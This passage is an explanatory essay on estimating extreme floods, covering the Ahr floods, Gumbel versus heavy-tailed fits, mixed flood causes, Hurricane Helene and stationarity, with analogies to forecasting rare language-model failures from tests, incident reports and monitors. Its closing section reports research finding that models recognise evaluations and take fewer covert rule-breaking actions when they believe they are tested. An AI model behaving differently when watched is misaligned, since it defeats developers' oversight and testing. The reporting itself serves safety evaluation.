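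The Ahr has also changed since 1804. People straightened and walled it in until it was almost a canal from Mayschoß to the Rhine, according to Haffke and Knieps (2025), and a given discharge now reaches a different height than it did then. Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler gives this as the reason for comparing discharges rather than water levels. A reconstruction that uses the old cross-section can correct for changes in the channel, but not for changes in the rest of the catchment. Stenger-Wolf and colleagues estimate that forest covered about 30% of the catchment in the early 19th century and covers 55% today, so the land probably held back less rain in 1804, and the same storm might produce a smaller flood now. The 2021 flood largely settled whether the 1804 flood was still relevant, because it showed that the modern valley could still produce a discharge close to that of 1804. Before 2021,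 a hydrologist could reasonably have given the old flood less weight because of these changes, but they did not justify leaving it out entirely.

The third objection is that chroniclers write about disasters and ignore ordinary high water, so adding their floods to a gauge record as if they were typical years would exaggerate the danger. The mark X₀ corrects for this as long as the list of floods above it is complete. If the list is missing some, the estimate will understate the danger. Suppose our chronicles had missed a second flood that passed 2,000. Including it would raise the hundred-year estimate from 1,990 to 2,060 and cut the return period of the 3,000 flood from 3,200 years to about 1,750. Dixon and colleagues simulated the effects of missing floods and of a wrong length for the historical period, and still recommended the method.

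The length of the historical period is easy to get wrong, because the period often begins with the flood that made people start keeping records. Counting from that flood guarantees that the period includes a disaster, which makes disasters look too frequent. Vorogushyn and colleagues corrected for this by moving the start of their series back from 1804 by about the average gap between floods above the threshold, which lengthened the series from 216 years to between 228 and 260.

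Sediments record floods from much further back than chronicles do, but it is harder to know which floods are missing from them. Researchers led by the Leipzig geographer Christoph Zielhofer found deposits from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804 on the Ahr's floodplain, along with traces of a previously unknown flood. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, places it near the end of the 5th century, while *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events*, a conference abstract, dates it to about the 6th. Later floods can wash away older deposits, so a missing layer is weak evidence that a century had no large floods. Finding one large flood in the 1,300 years before 1804 and three from 1804 to 2021 is therefore also weak evidence that the danger has risen sharply. A hydrologist could safely add the ancient flood to the second part of the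 likelihood, but should not add all 1,300 years to the third.

The state office has since started to collect the evidence it once left out. In *Historische Hochwassermarken verbessern Hochwasservorsorge* (2023), the Landesamt für Umwelt Rheinland-Pfalz asked the public to report old flood marks, because many of its gauges are less than 50 years old.

### Incident reports as flood marks

AI developers also have historical evidence, and the same likelihood function can include it. In our comparison, scored test prompts correspond to the measured years, incident reports to historical floods, and monitored queries without a recorded failure to the years when no flood passed the mark. The mark corresponds to the severity above which someone would have noticed and reported the failure.

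The developer in the Sacramento section fitted an exponential tail to the 30 highest of 3,000 scores, which put the one-in-a-billion level 16.1 units above the threshold. Suppose the model then answers ten million queries, and the developer receives one report, of a response 12 units above the threshold. Suppose also that the developer believes people would report anything more than 8 units above it. The fitted curve predicts about 34 such responses, so a single report suggests a lighter tail. Refitting with all three parts of the likelihood lowers the one-in-a-billion level to 12.1 units and cuts the estimated frequency of responses above the old level by a factor of about 200.

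The refit is only as accurate as the assumed reporting rate. If people report just 3% of responses above the mark, the original curve predicts one report, which is what the developer received, and there is no reason to lower the forecast. The detection rate also matters when the record contains no failures. If monitoring catches a fraction d of failures, m queries without a recorded failure limit the failure rate to about 3/(md), not 3/m. Ten million such queries under a monitor that catches one failure in ten therefore give the same limit as one million under a monitor that catches every failure.

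Unlike a hydrologist, a developer can measure part of d by planting known failures in the traffic and counting how many the monitor catches. Reports from users are harder to correct for. A larger flood leaves more traces and more witnesses, so the chronicles are least likely to omit the worst floods. But a user who asks a language model for weapon instructions and gets them has good reason not to report it. Some of the worst failures may therefore be the least reported, and raising the mark X₀ could make a list of incidents less complete, even though it makes a list of floods more complete.

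Incident reports often lack a count of queries. A screenshot of a shocking answer shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. If nobody knows how many ordinary answers the model gave in the same period, any frequency the developer estimates will repeat the error in the middle row of the table, where the old flood looked about seven times as frequent as it should have.

Failures of earlier models raise the same problem as floods in a changed river, but a developer, unlike a hydrologist, can run the old prompt on the new model many times and score the responses with the current grader. However, if the developer has trained the new model to refuse that prompt, a good result shows mainly that the training worked and little about similar prompts that nobody has reported.

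## Gumbel or heavier tails: what long rainfall records showed

The curve fitted to 74 measured years at Altenahr had a shape parameter of 0.06, close to the zero of a Gumbel distribution, and it failed badly in 2021. For decades, engineers often set this parameter to zero by choosing the Gumbel distribution instead of estimating it, especially for rainfall, from which they usually calculate the design floods of major structures. In the two-part study *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, Koutsoyiannis (2004) argues that this practice underestimates the rarest storms and that most records are too short to show the error.

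### Why engineers chose Gumbel

A theorem seemed to justify using the Gumbel distribution. If a year's storms follow a normal, lognormal, gamma, exponential or Weibull distribution, the distribution of the largest storm approaches a Gumbel as the number of storms grows. Hydrologists commonly used all five, and less often used the heavier-tailed distributions whose maxima approach a distribution with positive ξ.

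Gumbel is also easy to fit. Its scale σ is 0.78 times the standard deviation of the annual maxima, and its location μ is their mean minus 0.577σ. Fitting a free shape parameter also requires the skewness, which is estimated less reliably. On Gumbel graph paper, where the horizontal axis is −ln(−ln G), the distribution is a straight line, so an engineer can check the fit by eye. Koutsoyiannis adds that most textbooks left out the heavier-tailed alternative and that many institutions suggested or required Gumbel.

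Among curves without an upper limit, Gumbel gives the lowest levels at long return periods. An engineer who uses it when the true tail is heavier will build too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for language models also assume a Gumbel-type tail, so they could be too low for the same reason.

### Two curves that agree for thirty years

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions* (2013), used the medians of more than 10,000 daily records to construct a typical rain gauge, with 87 wet days a year averaging 9.86 mm each. They described the wet days with a generalized gamma distribution, derived the exact distribution of the annual maximum, and matched two curves to it, a Gumbel and a generalized extreme value distribution with ξ = 0.10. We calculated the return levels, in millimetres of rain in a day, from their published parameters. The last column is approximate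 because those parameters are rounded, and we adjusted the scale to restore the 9.86 mm average.

| Return period | Gumbel | ξ = 0.10 | Exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| 10 years | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| 30 years | 133 | 138 | 139 |
| 100 years | 159 | 172 | 174 |
| 1,000 years | 208 | 251 | 248 |
| 10,000 years | 257 | 350 | 332 |

For return periods up to 30 years, the two fitted curves differ by less than 5 mm. At 1,000 years they differ by 43 mm, and the Gumbel curve's 1,000-year storm comes about once in 310 years on the heavier-tailed curve. The difference hardly matters for city drains, which engineers design for return periods of five or ten years. But a dam that should have only a 1% chance of overtopping in a century has to withstand the 10,000-year flood.

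With a single 30-year record, the Gumbel curve may still be the safer choice. Its thousand-year level is 17% below the heavier curve's in the table, and has a standard error of about 11% if the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. Fitting ξ to the same 30 maxima removes that bias but adds a much larger chance error. The standard error of ξ is about 0.16, and changing ξ by that much, with the other two parameters fixed, moves the thousand-year level from 251 mm down to 170 mm or up to 424 mm. A better option is to replace Gumbel's ξ = 0 with a more realistic fixed value, which has to come from other records.

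### What the long records showed

To test what short records can reveal, Koutsoyiannis first generated artificial annual maxima with a true ξ of 0.15. He then estimated ξ from them by the method of moments, which uses the ordinary skewness. The average estimate was about zero with 20 years of data and only 0.03 with 50. L-moments reduced the bias to about 0.04 at 20 years, but a standard test based on them still failed to reject the Gumbel distribution in 80% of the 20-year records and 62% of the 50-year records. Passing such a test was therefore only weak evidence that an engineer's data followed a Gumbel distribution.

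Koutsoyiannis then collected 169 daily rainfall records of 100 to 154 years each, 141 of them from the United States and the rest from Britain, France, Italy and Greece. More than 90% gave a positive shape parameter ξ when he used L-moments or maximum likelihood. The average was 0.10, and the L-moment estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. To test whether this range reflected real differences in climate, he simulated 169 records of the same lengths, all with the same ξ, and got almost the same spread. He concluded that the stations could share one value of ξ.

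If so, a hydrologist can divide each record by its mean and merge them all, as in the index-flood method. The merged record has 18,065 station-years. Gumbel was clearly too low beyond the 50-year level, but the heavier-tailed curves were also too low beyond about 500 years. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = 0.093. Koutsoyiannis refitted the curve with extra weight on the largest values, which raised ξ to 0.15, and recommended that value for long return periods. By our calculation, the thousand-year storm is 2.8 times the average annual maximum with Gumbel, 3.3 times with maximum likelihood, and 3.7 times with the weighted fit. The case against Gumbel is therefore stronger than the case for 0.15, which depends on the choice to give the largest storms extra weight.

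Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis repeated the investigation with 15,137 records from around the world, each 40 to 163 years long. They discarded a year's maximum only if at least a third of the year's data were missing and the maximum was among the lowest 40% in its record. This rule kept large storms measured in incomplete years. They estimated ξ by L-moments and found that the estimate depended on the length of the record.

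| Record length | Records | Mean ξ | Standard deviation of ξ | Share with positive ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 years | 1,161 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 72% |
| 61–70 years | 3,972 | 0.089 | 0.124 | 78% |
| 91–100 years | 1,164 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 87% |
| 121 years or more | 480 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 91% |

Long records might come from different climates than short ones, so this table alone does not prove that length is responsible. But Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also took the 5,049 records of at least 80 years and cut them into pieces of 10 to 115 years. The same pattern appeared, and they described it with two formulas for a record of L years:

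mean of ξ = 0.114 − 0.69 L^(−0.98)

standard deviation of ξ = 0.045 + 1.27 L^(−0.70)

For 10-year pieces, the formulas give ξ a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For 30-year pieces, they give 0.09 and 0.16. As L grows without limit, the mean approaches 0.114 and the standard deviation approaches 0.045. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis interpret this remaining spread as real variation between places. About 99% of stations would then have a ξ between 0 and 0.23. These limits are extrapolated from pieces of at most 115 years. At that length the mean has nearly levelled off, but the standard deviation is still about twice its supposed limit, so the limit of 0.045 depends much more on the chosen formula than the limit of 0.114 does.

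The two formulas also provide a correction for short records. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis subtract the mean for the record length from an estimate, multiply the difference by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and add the result to the worldwide average of 0.114. With a 30-year record, an estimate of −0.10 becomes 0.06 and an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.17. The corrected estimates have the right spread across many stations. For a single station, multiplying by the square of that ratio gives the smallest expected error (our calculation, assuming normal distributions). This turns −0.10 into 0.10 and 0.30 into 0.13, so a hydrologist with 30 years of local data should stay very close to the worldwide average.

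Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis advise against using a negative estimate of the shape parameter ξ for rainfall, and suggest replacing it with zero or, for more safety, 0.114. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014), a follow-up that uses peaks over threshold, also corrects ξ for short records, because uncorrected estimates systematically understate the extremes.

Flood peaks depend on soil, snow and the shape of the valley as well as on rainfall, so a ξ of 0.114 for rain does not apply directly to a river. *Understanding Heavy Tails of Flood Peak Distributions* (Merz, 2022) reports that flood peaks often have heavy tails too, but that how heavy is very difficult to predict. This agrees with the British finding that catchment properties explain less than 4% of the variation in L-skewness.

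### When the limit is too far away

The theorem behind the Gumbel distribution holds in the limit as the number of storms in a year goes to infinity. Koutsoyiannis estimates that a site has roughly ten to a hundred storms or floods a year. He plotted the exact distribution of the largest of n values drawn from a Weibull distribution with tail probability exp(−y^k) and k = 0.5. The plot should approach a straight line on Gumbel paper as n grows, but it was still visibly curved when n was a million.

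A standard approximation shows why. Near the typical size of the largest of n Weibull values, the tail behaves as if it had a shape parameter of

ξ ≈ (1 − k)/(k ln n)

With k = 0.5, this is 0.22 for a hundred storms a year and 0.07 for a million. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10^43 storms a year.

Storms that vary from season to season can also thicken the tail. Suppose that within any one season the chance of a storm larger than y is e^(−αy), an exponential tail. If α changes between seasons and follows a gamma distribution with shape τ and rate β, the chance averaged over all seasons is

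P(Y > y) = (1 + y/β)^(−τ)

This is a heavy tail with ξ = 1/τ, although the tail for each season is light. In another of Koutsoyiannis's simulations, α switched at random between only two values. The limiting distribution is still Gumbel, but a curve fitted to 4,000 simulated maxima had a ξ of 0.20.

A positive ξ in annual maxima is therefore weak evidence about the limit. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis found poor convergence even with ten million values per block. In the table of return levels, the exact distribution belongs to the family whose maxima converge to Gumbel, but the curve with ξ = 0.10 follows it closely up to the thousand-year level. At 10,000 years, the heavier curve is 18 mm too high and Gumbel is 75 mm too low. The heavier curve is better for designing a dam, but only because it has roughly the right shape over the range an engineer needs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that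 this will hold at longer return periods.

### Klemeš's objection

Vít Klemeš, a hydrologist in Canada, thought that arguments over the best curve missed a more basic problem. In *Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1989), he called most methods in the field interpolation formulas, which can become unreliable and dangerous when hydrologists use them to extrapolate. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he disputed the claim that more refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more credible than those from the empirical methods of 50 years earlier.

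On the Ahr, the fitted distribution matched ordinary floods closely even though its tail was wrong. Engelke and colleagues note that a region without data contains no information, so any guarantee there requires an extra assumption. Extreme value theory makes the mild assumption that the tail has nearly reached its limiting form at the threshold. Even that is doubtful for a year's worth of storms, because convergence is slow.

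Klemeš's own alternative, in *Probability of extreme hydrometeorological events* (1993), was to use more physics. He treated an extreme event as a combination of components and built its distribution by listing every physically plausible combination of the components for which data exist. For example, thirty years of data on storm rainfall, soil moisture and snowmelt give 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 combinations, including some the river has never experienced, such as a record storm on saturated soil. He aimed to estimate only the order of magnitude of the probability. The method requires the hydrologist to know which combinations are plausible, since wet soil and heavy storms may occur together more often than they would by chance. It also cannot produce a storm larger than any on record unless the hydrologist extrapolates the rainfall too.

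Pooling addresses the objection by replacing extrapolation in time with the assumption that all 169 stations share one distribution apart from scale. If they do, their merged record should contain about 18 storms of a size that each station would see on average once in 1,000 years. This assumption is easier to check than an extrapolation because the differences between stations can be measured, but noisy estimates of ξ limit how well it can be checked.

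### Using every storm

A third response is to use all the ordinary storms instead of keeping only each year's largest. If F(x) is the probability that one storm stays at or below x, and a year has n independent storms, the year's largest stays at or below x with probability F(x)^n. No limit theorem is needed. The metastatistical approach extends this to years that differ from one another. A hydrologist fits F separately to each year, or to short groups of years, and averages over the M years of record:

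G(x) = (1/M) × Σ [F(x; θ_j)]^(n_j)

Here n_j is the number of storms in year j and θ_j stands for that year's fitted parameters. The average keeps the year-to-year variation that can produce a heavy tail, but chance errors in the yearly fits add some false variation.

Fitting a distribution to all wet days, instead of only the annual maxima, could make estimates much more precise. In our example, wet-day rainfall follows the same Weibull distribution every year, with k = 0.8. Thirty years with 87 wet days each then give 2,610 values instead of 30, and the standard error of the thousand-year level is about 5%, less than half that of a Gumbel fit to the maxima. The real gain would be smaller because wet days come in spells and are not independent.

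The weak point is the choice of F. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also described their typical gauge with a second distribution, Burr type XII, which matches the generalized gamma in its mean, L-variation and L-skewness on wet days. We calculated a thousand-year level of about 359 mm with the Burr distribution and 248 mm with the generalized gamma. In 30 years, the Burr distribution predicts about four days with more than 110 mm and the generalized gamma about three, so 30 years of data would hardly distinguish them. Both are reasonable descriptions of ordinary rain, but the choice between them changes the thousand-year level by 45%, about ten times the standard error. Klemeš's objection about annual maxima therefore also applies to daily rainfall.

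### Testing on withheld years

Hydrologists can compare methods by fitting each to part of a record and checking its forecasts against the remaining years. This is worth doing because a curve that fits a short record may not fit a longer one. Koutsoyiannis recalls that 136 years of annual rainfall maxima from Athens follow a heavy-tailed curve, while short stretches of the same record look like Gumbel.

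The natural test is to count how often the withheld years exceed the forecast hundred-year level. As the section on record length showed, even with the correct type of curve, about 1.5% of years will exceed that level, rather than 1%, when the curve's parameters are estimated from 30 normally distributed values. A fair comparison has to allow for this.

In our typical-gauge example, rainfall under the heavier curve exceeds Gumbel's hundred-year level in 1.5% of years, even with no error in the fitted parameters. Over 70 withheld years at one gauge, that means an average of 1.1 exceedances if the heavier curve is true and 0.7 if Gumbel is, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, requires about 2,400 independent station-years, or 34 gauges with 70 withheld years each. Withheld data pooled across a region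 can therefore show that Gumbel is wrong for the region long before data from any one town can show it for that town.

A good method should produce about the right number of exceedances and give similar estimates from different parts of the same record. Gumbel's estimates are stable even where they are too low, because it has no shape parameter to estimate. Judged by stability alone, it would beat a heavier-tailed curve fitted separately at each gauge. A heavier-tailed curve with its shape parameter ξ fixed from pooled records should be nearly as stable as Gumbel and come closer to the right number of exceedances.

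The test loses power at longer return periods. The curve with ξ = 0.10 and the exact distribution differ by less than 2% at the hundred-year level, so no realistic number of withheld years would distinguish them. They differ by 5% at the 10,000-year level, but detecting that difference takes roughly 400,000 independent station-years. The worldwide collection has about 1.1 million station-years, but they are not all independent, because neighbouring gauges measure many of the same storms. An engineer using the whole collection would also have to assume that rainfall at a dam site in one climate has the same tail as rainfall at gauges in all the others.

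## Floods with more than one cause, and rivers that change

The flood curves in the earlier sections treat a river's annual floods as draws from a single distribution that stays the same over time. Many rivers do not fit this model because more than one kind of weather floods them. In eastern Oregon, melting snow causes most annual floods. On 14 June 1903, a hailstorm crossed the valley of Balm Fork, a small stream there, in less than half an hour. The resulting flood killed more than 250 people in the town of Heppner. *Strange Floods* (Smith, Cox and colleagues, 2018) gives its peak as about 1,000 cubic metres per second, roughly 200 times the stream's ten-year flood. No gauge in the region has measured anything comparable, so a curve fitted to the snowmelt floods would not show that such a flood was possible.

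### The cause of the largest floods

Smith and colleagues calculated the upper tail ratio, which is the largest flood on record divided by the ten-year flood, for 8,911 US gauges. The median ratio was 1.42 for records of 14 to 22 years and 2.13 for records of 75 to 86 years, so a longer record usually includes a more extreme flood. At 123 gauges east of the Mississippi, the largest flood was more than five times the ten-year flood. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, caused two thirds of those floods, and five hurricanes caused more than 40% of them.

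Liu, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Tropical Cyclone Flooding in the Carolinas*, counted the floods from tropical cyclones at 411 gauges in North and South Carolina between 1930 and 2018.

| Floods counted | Share caused by tropical cyclones |
|---|---|
| All annual floods | 16% |
| Ten largest at each gauge | 28% |
| Larger than the ten-year flood | 39% |
| Largest at each gauge | 55% |
| At least five times the ten-year flood | 91% |

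They attributed a flood to a cyclone if the storm's centre came within 500 km of the gauge at about the same time. This rule probably counts some unrelated floods, but coincidence alone would not make the cyclone share rise so steeply with flood size. The last row contains only 22 floods, out of more than 18,000 annual peaks. At that rate, a 40-year record has about a 5% chance of including one (our calculation). A typical record in the Carolinas therefore includes several cyclone floods but none of the most extreme ones.

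*Tropical or extratropical cyclones* (2024) reports a similar contrast in coastal flooding on the south-eastern Atlantic coast. Ordinary extratropical storms are twice as likely as tropical cyclones to cause the flood impacts of a typical year, but in hundred-year events, tropical cyclones are 30 times more likely to affect people.

Extreme floods can have common causes. Thunderstorms often flood the Republican River in Nebraska, and in May 1935 they raised it to 71 times its ten-year flood. Smith and colleagues also found that most record floods came in a season when the river often floods, even where the record was more than five times the ten-year flood. Season is only a rough guide to cause, but this result suggests that many extreme floods come from an exceptionally large storm of a familiar kind.

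### Combining two curves

If two causes act independently, a hydrologist can fit a separate curve to the floods from each and multiply them. Let F₁(x) be the probability that the year's largest ordinary flood stays at or below x, and F₂(x) the same probability for cyclone floods. The largest flood of either kind stays at or below x with probability

F(x) = F₁(x)F₂(x)

A year without a cyclone counts as one in which the cyclone flood stayed below x. The probability that a year's largest flood exceeds x is 1 − F₁(x)F₂(x), which for rare floods is almost exactly the sum of the exceedance probabilities for the two causes.

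The invented river from the first section can serve as an example. Its ordinary peaks pass 1,000 cubic metres per second once a year on average and have an exponential tail with a scale of 200. Suppose that tropical cyclones also push the river past 1,000, but only once in 50 years on average, and that their floods exceed it by an average of 1,000, again with an exponential tail. Then

F₁(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − 1,000)/200]}

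F₂(x) = exp{−0.02 exp[−(x − 1,000)/1,000]}

A 40-year record has a 45% chance of containing no cyclone flood. Suppose the hydrologist has a record without one and estimates the curve for ordinary floods perfectly.

| Return period | Estimate from the 40-year record | True level with both causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,461 | 1,487 |
| 100 years | 1,921 | 2,129 |
| 1,000 years | 2,382 | 3,996 |

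The ten-year estimate is almost right, but the river will pass the estimated hundred-year level about once in 56 years and the estimated thousand-year level about once in 166. The hydrologist's curve gives a flood of 4,000 a return period of more than three million years, when the true figure is about 1,000 years. Checking the curve against the record would not reveal the mistake, because the curve describes all 40 measured floods correctly. By the rule of three, 40 years without a cyclone flood only put an upper limit of about 7.5% a year on the frequency of such floods, almost four times the true rate.

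A longer record that includes some cyclone floods can instead lead to overestimates of the rarest floods if the hydrologist fits one curve to all the floods. The true level rises by 642 between the 10-year and 100-year floods and by 1,867 between the 100-year and 1,000-year floods. A single generalized Pareto curve would need a shape parameter ξ of about 0.46 to match these rises, although the floods from each cause separately have a ξ of zero. The single curve gives about 9,400 for the 10,000-year flood, while the true level is about 6,300.

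A high ξ can therefore indicate a second cause. *Flood peak distributions for the eastern United States* (2010) examined 572 gauges with at least 75 years of record and linked unusually high estimates of ξ to tropical cyclones. When Smith and colleagues simulated records from single curves, only a positive ξ reproduced the largest upper tail ratios. They also tried mixtures of curves and still concluded that heavy tails were needed, so separating the causes may not remove the heavy tail entirely.

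The product formula assumes that the two causes are independent, but an error in this assumption has a limited effect. However the causes are related, the chance that either one exceeds x is at least the larger of their separate chances and at most their sum. For a flood of 1,921, these limits are 1.0% and 1.8% a year. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the upper limit, so an engineer who assumes it wrongly will slightly overestimate the danger.

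Estimating F₂ is much harder. In our example, pooling 50 similar rivers with 40 years of record each would supply about 40 cyclone floods, but many would come from the same storms. In the Carolinas, ten storms caused 75% of the record floods that Liu and colleagues attributed to tropical cyclones.

The older federal method, Bulletin 17B, assumes that all annual peaks come from one population. Barth, Villarini and Nayak (2015) note that this assumption complicates flood estimates in the western United States, where records often mix several kinds of flood.

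### Hurricane Helene

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the mountains of western North Carolina and eastern Tennessee, hundreds of kilometres from where it came ashore in Florida. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Helene* (2025) describes how heavy rain ahead of it saturated the soil and raised the rivers before the storm's core arrived. The storm killed at least 249 people in the United States, more than any hurricane to strike the mainland since Katrina in 2005.

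During Helene, the French Broad River at Asheville reached 24.67 feet, according to provisional USGS data. The previous record was 23.10 feet, from a flood in July 1916 caused by two hurricanes in quick succession. Liu and colleagues give the 1916 peak as 3,115 cubic metres per second, 2.6 times the next largest flood in 124 years of record. A hydrologist who ignored 1916 would have had no flood above about 1,200 cubic metres per second in the record before Helene.

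Including the 1916 flood makes Helene much less surprising. If both floods were of similar size, the river has had two in about 130 years. That gives a rough return period of 65 years, with a 90% interval from about 20 to 370 years (our calculation, assuming a steady flood rate). Water levels are an imperfect guide to discharge because a river's channel changes over a century. Other rivers had no comparable precedent. The Pigeon River at Newport, Tennessee, rose more than eight feet above its previous record, set in 1902.

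*Flooding from Hurricane Helene and associated impacts* (2025) describes Helene's floods as "not entirely unprecedented", because several tropical cyclones had flooded the region before, including more than one in 2004. Yet few residents had flood insurance. About 14% of buildings in the eastern third of North Carolina were insured, and the rate in inland areas was less than a tenth of that.

Helene also made the tails of the fitted curves heavier in the affected areas, according to Villarini's *Connecting tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall and flooding in orographic settings*, which compared estimates of ξ with and without the storm. Official estimates will need updating too, since the USGS's *Magnitude and Frequency of Floods for Rural Streams* (2023), which covers Georgia and the Carolinas, uses data only up to 2017.

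Adding Helene's flood to a single curve treats it as an unusually large draw from the same population as every spring flood. *Rethinking flood risk* (2026) argues for accounting for different flood processes, and for estimating very low exceedance probabilities rather than designing for a supposed maximum. Separate curves for each process would also limit how much one storm can distort the estimate for ordinary floods, but Helene could still dominate the cyclone curve, which is based on few large events.

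A refit after a disaster can also overestimate the danger. Abbasian, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Flood frequency sampling error* that three exceptional floods, with a combined likelihood of less than 2%, strongly affected the estimates from a 90-year record of the Kickapoo River in Wisconsin.

### The dispute over stationarity

Fitting a separate curve for each cause still assumes that the causes stay as frequent and as severe as they were. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that water managers should stop making this assumption by default, because climate change was altering the averages and extremes of rainfall and river flow, so the past no longer showed the range of future floods. The paper called for models whose probabilities change over time.

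Lins and Cohn replied in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* (2011) that rivers naturally have wet and dry spells lasting decades. A short record taken during such a spell can show a convincing trend that later disappears. They thought a simple model with well-understood flaws might be better than a sophisticated one that nobody could check.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis made a more conceptual objection in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards* (2014). They argued that stationarity is a property of a model, and that a stationary model can describe a river that changes greatly from decade to decade. A non-stationary model needs a rule for how the probabilities will change, and the rule must hold in the future as well as in the data. A trend line fitted to past floods provides such a rule only if the hydrologist has a physical reason to extend it.

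In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby argued that the error added by a trend model's extra parameters can be larger than the difference the trend makes. They recommended keeping the stationary model as a benchmark unless evidence from outside the flood record supports a specific change.

A simple calculation shows when a trend helps. Suppose the logarithms of a river's annual floods vary around their mean with standard deviation s, and a hydrologist has n independent years. A fitted straight-line trend has a standard error of

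s√{12/[n(n² − 1)]} per year

With 40 years of data, this is 0.014s per year. To forecast the average flood 20 years after the record ends, the hydrologist can use the mean of the record, which has a chance error of 0.16s, or extend the trend, which has a chance error of 0.56s. The mean is also biased if floods are growing. Adding the squares of the chance error and the bias shows that extending the trend gives the better forecast only if the true trend is larger than the standard error of the estimated trend.

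On a river as variable as the American River at Sacramento, floods would have to grow by about 69% over 40 years to pass that point. If floods in neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.2, they would have to grow by about 90%, which supports Lins and Cohn's concern about natural wet and dry spells. With 93 independent years of data, growth of only 16% per 40 years would be enough. The critics of fitted trends therefore have a strong case when the data come from a single gauge with a short record.

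Their case is weaker when the hydrologist knows why the river changed. If a dam began operating in 1956, the hydrologist can separate the floods before that date from those after it without estimating a trend. *Flood peak distributions for the eastern United States* found that abrupt changes were more common than gradual trends, and that many of them coincided with river regulation. It found little evidence that climate change had increased floods there by 2009. Collins, Hodgkins and colleagues (2022), in *The occurrence of large floods in the United States*, also found few significant trends in large floods nationwide.

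Such results do not show that flood risk has stayed the same. In the 40-year example, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if floods grew more than fourfold over the period. Data from many gauges can reveal smaller changes, but the floods that matter most are rare at every gauge. In the Carolinas, Liu and colleagues found that the annual number of cyclone floods had risen since 1950, but the increase was not statistically significant.

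A trend fitted to annual floods can also miss a change in the cause of the largest ones. Suppose cyclone floods on our invented river become twice as frequent. The hundred-year flood rises by 15%, from 2,129 to 2,457. But the expected number of cyclone floods in a 40-year record rises only from 0.8 to 1.6, so the trend would mostly reflect ordinary floods, which had not changed.

### What US agencies do now

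The USGS asks federal agencies to use Bulletin 17C in all planning that involves water. The method assumes stationarity by default. Engineers may use parameters that change over time if they have enough scientific evidence to quantify the change, but they must document and justify the choice. The burden of proof is therefore on the engineer who wants to include a trend, much as Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend.

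Rainfall estimates are moving further from the assumption of stationarity. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the tables of extreme rainfall that American engineers use to design drains, culverts and some dams. The current tables, Atlas 14, assume that the rainfall distribution does not change. NOAA designed their replacement, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first includes trends in the measured rainfall, and the second uses climate models to adjust the estimates for future conditions. NOAA planned to publish them in 2026 and 2027.

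Atlas 15 partly addresses the objections to trends. It uses data from many rain gauges, which reduces chance error, and its projections are based on physics rather than a line extended from old data. However, any errors the climate models make about rare storms carry over into those projections. Engineers must also still convert the rainfall into river flow to estimate floods, and soil wetness can change the result considerably, as it did when Helene hit ground that was already wet.

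### Kinds of prompt missing from the test

Prompts to a language model also come in different kinds, and a rare kind can cause most of the failures. A kind that makes up one prompt in 100,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 3,000, but it appears about 10,000 times in a billion prompts.

The formula for combining kinds of prompt differs slightly from the one for floods. Several causes can flood a river in the same year, and the annual maximum is the largest result. Each prompt belongs to only one kind, so the probabilities are averaged. If the rare kind makes up a share w of all prompts, the chance that a response scores x or less is

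F(x) = (1 − w)F₁(x) + wF₂(x)

Suppose the model fails on one in a billion ordinary prompts and on 10% of the rare kind. If w, the share of prompts that are of the rare kind, is one in 100,000, a billion queries produce about one failure from ordinary prompts and about 1,000 from the rare kind. A developer whose test missed the rare kind would forecast only about one failure.

If the developer knows that the rare kind exists, the solution is to test it separately. Three thousand independent prompts of that kind without a failure would put an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate, or about ten failures in a billion queries overall. With the same number of random prompts, the limit would be about a million failures in a billion queries. Hydrologists benefit similarly from analysing cyclone floods separately, but they have to wait for more cyclones, whereas a developer can write more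 prompts. The developer still has to estimate w from real usage, and any error in w changes the forecast in proportion.

Targeted testing cannot help with kinds of prompt that nobody has thought of, but the sample gives some evidence of how common they are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates this from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 30 kinds appear once each in 3,000 prompts, the chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen kind is about 30/3,000, or 1%. A billion queries would then include about ten million prompts of kinds missing from the test. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides prompts into kinds, and it doesn't measure how often the unseen kinds cause failures.

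### Tests that a model can recognize

A developer who samples the right mixture of prompts can still get the wrong failure rate, because a model's responses can change when a prompt shows signs of coming from an evaluation. Flood estimation does not have this problem, since measuring a river does not change its floods.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested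 took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test.

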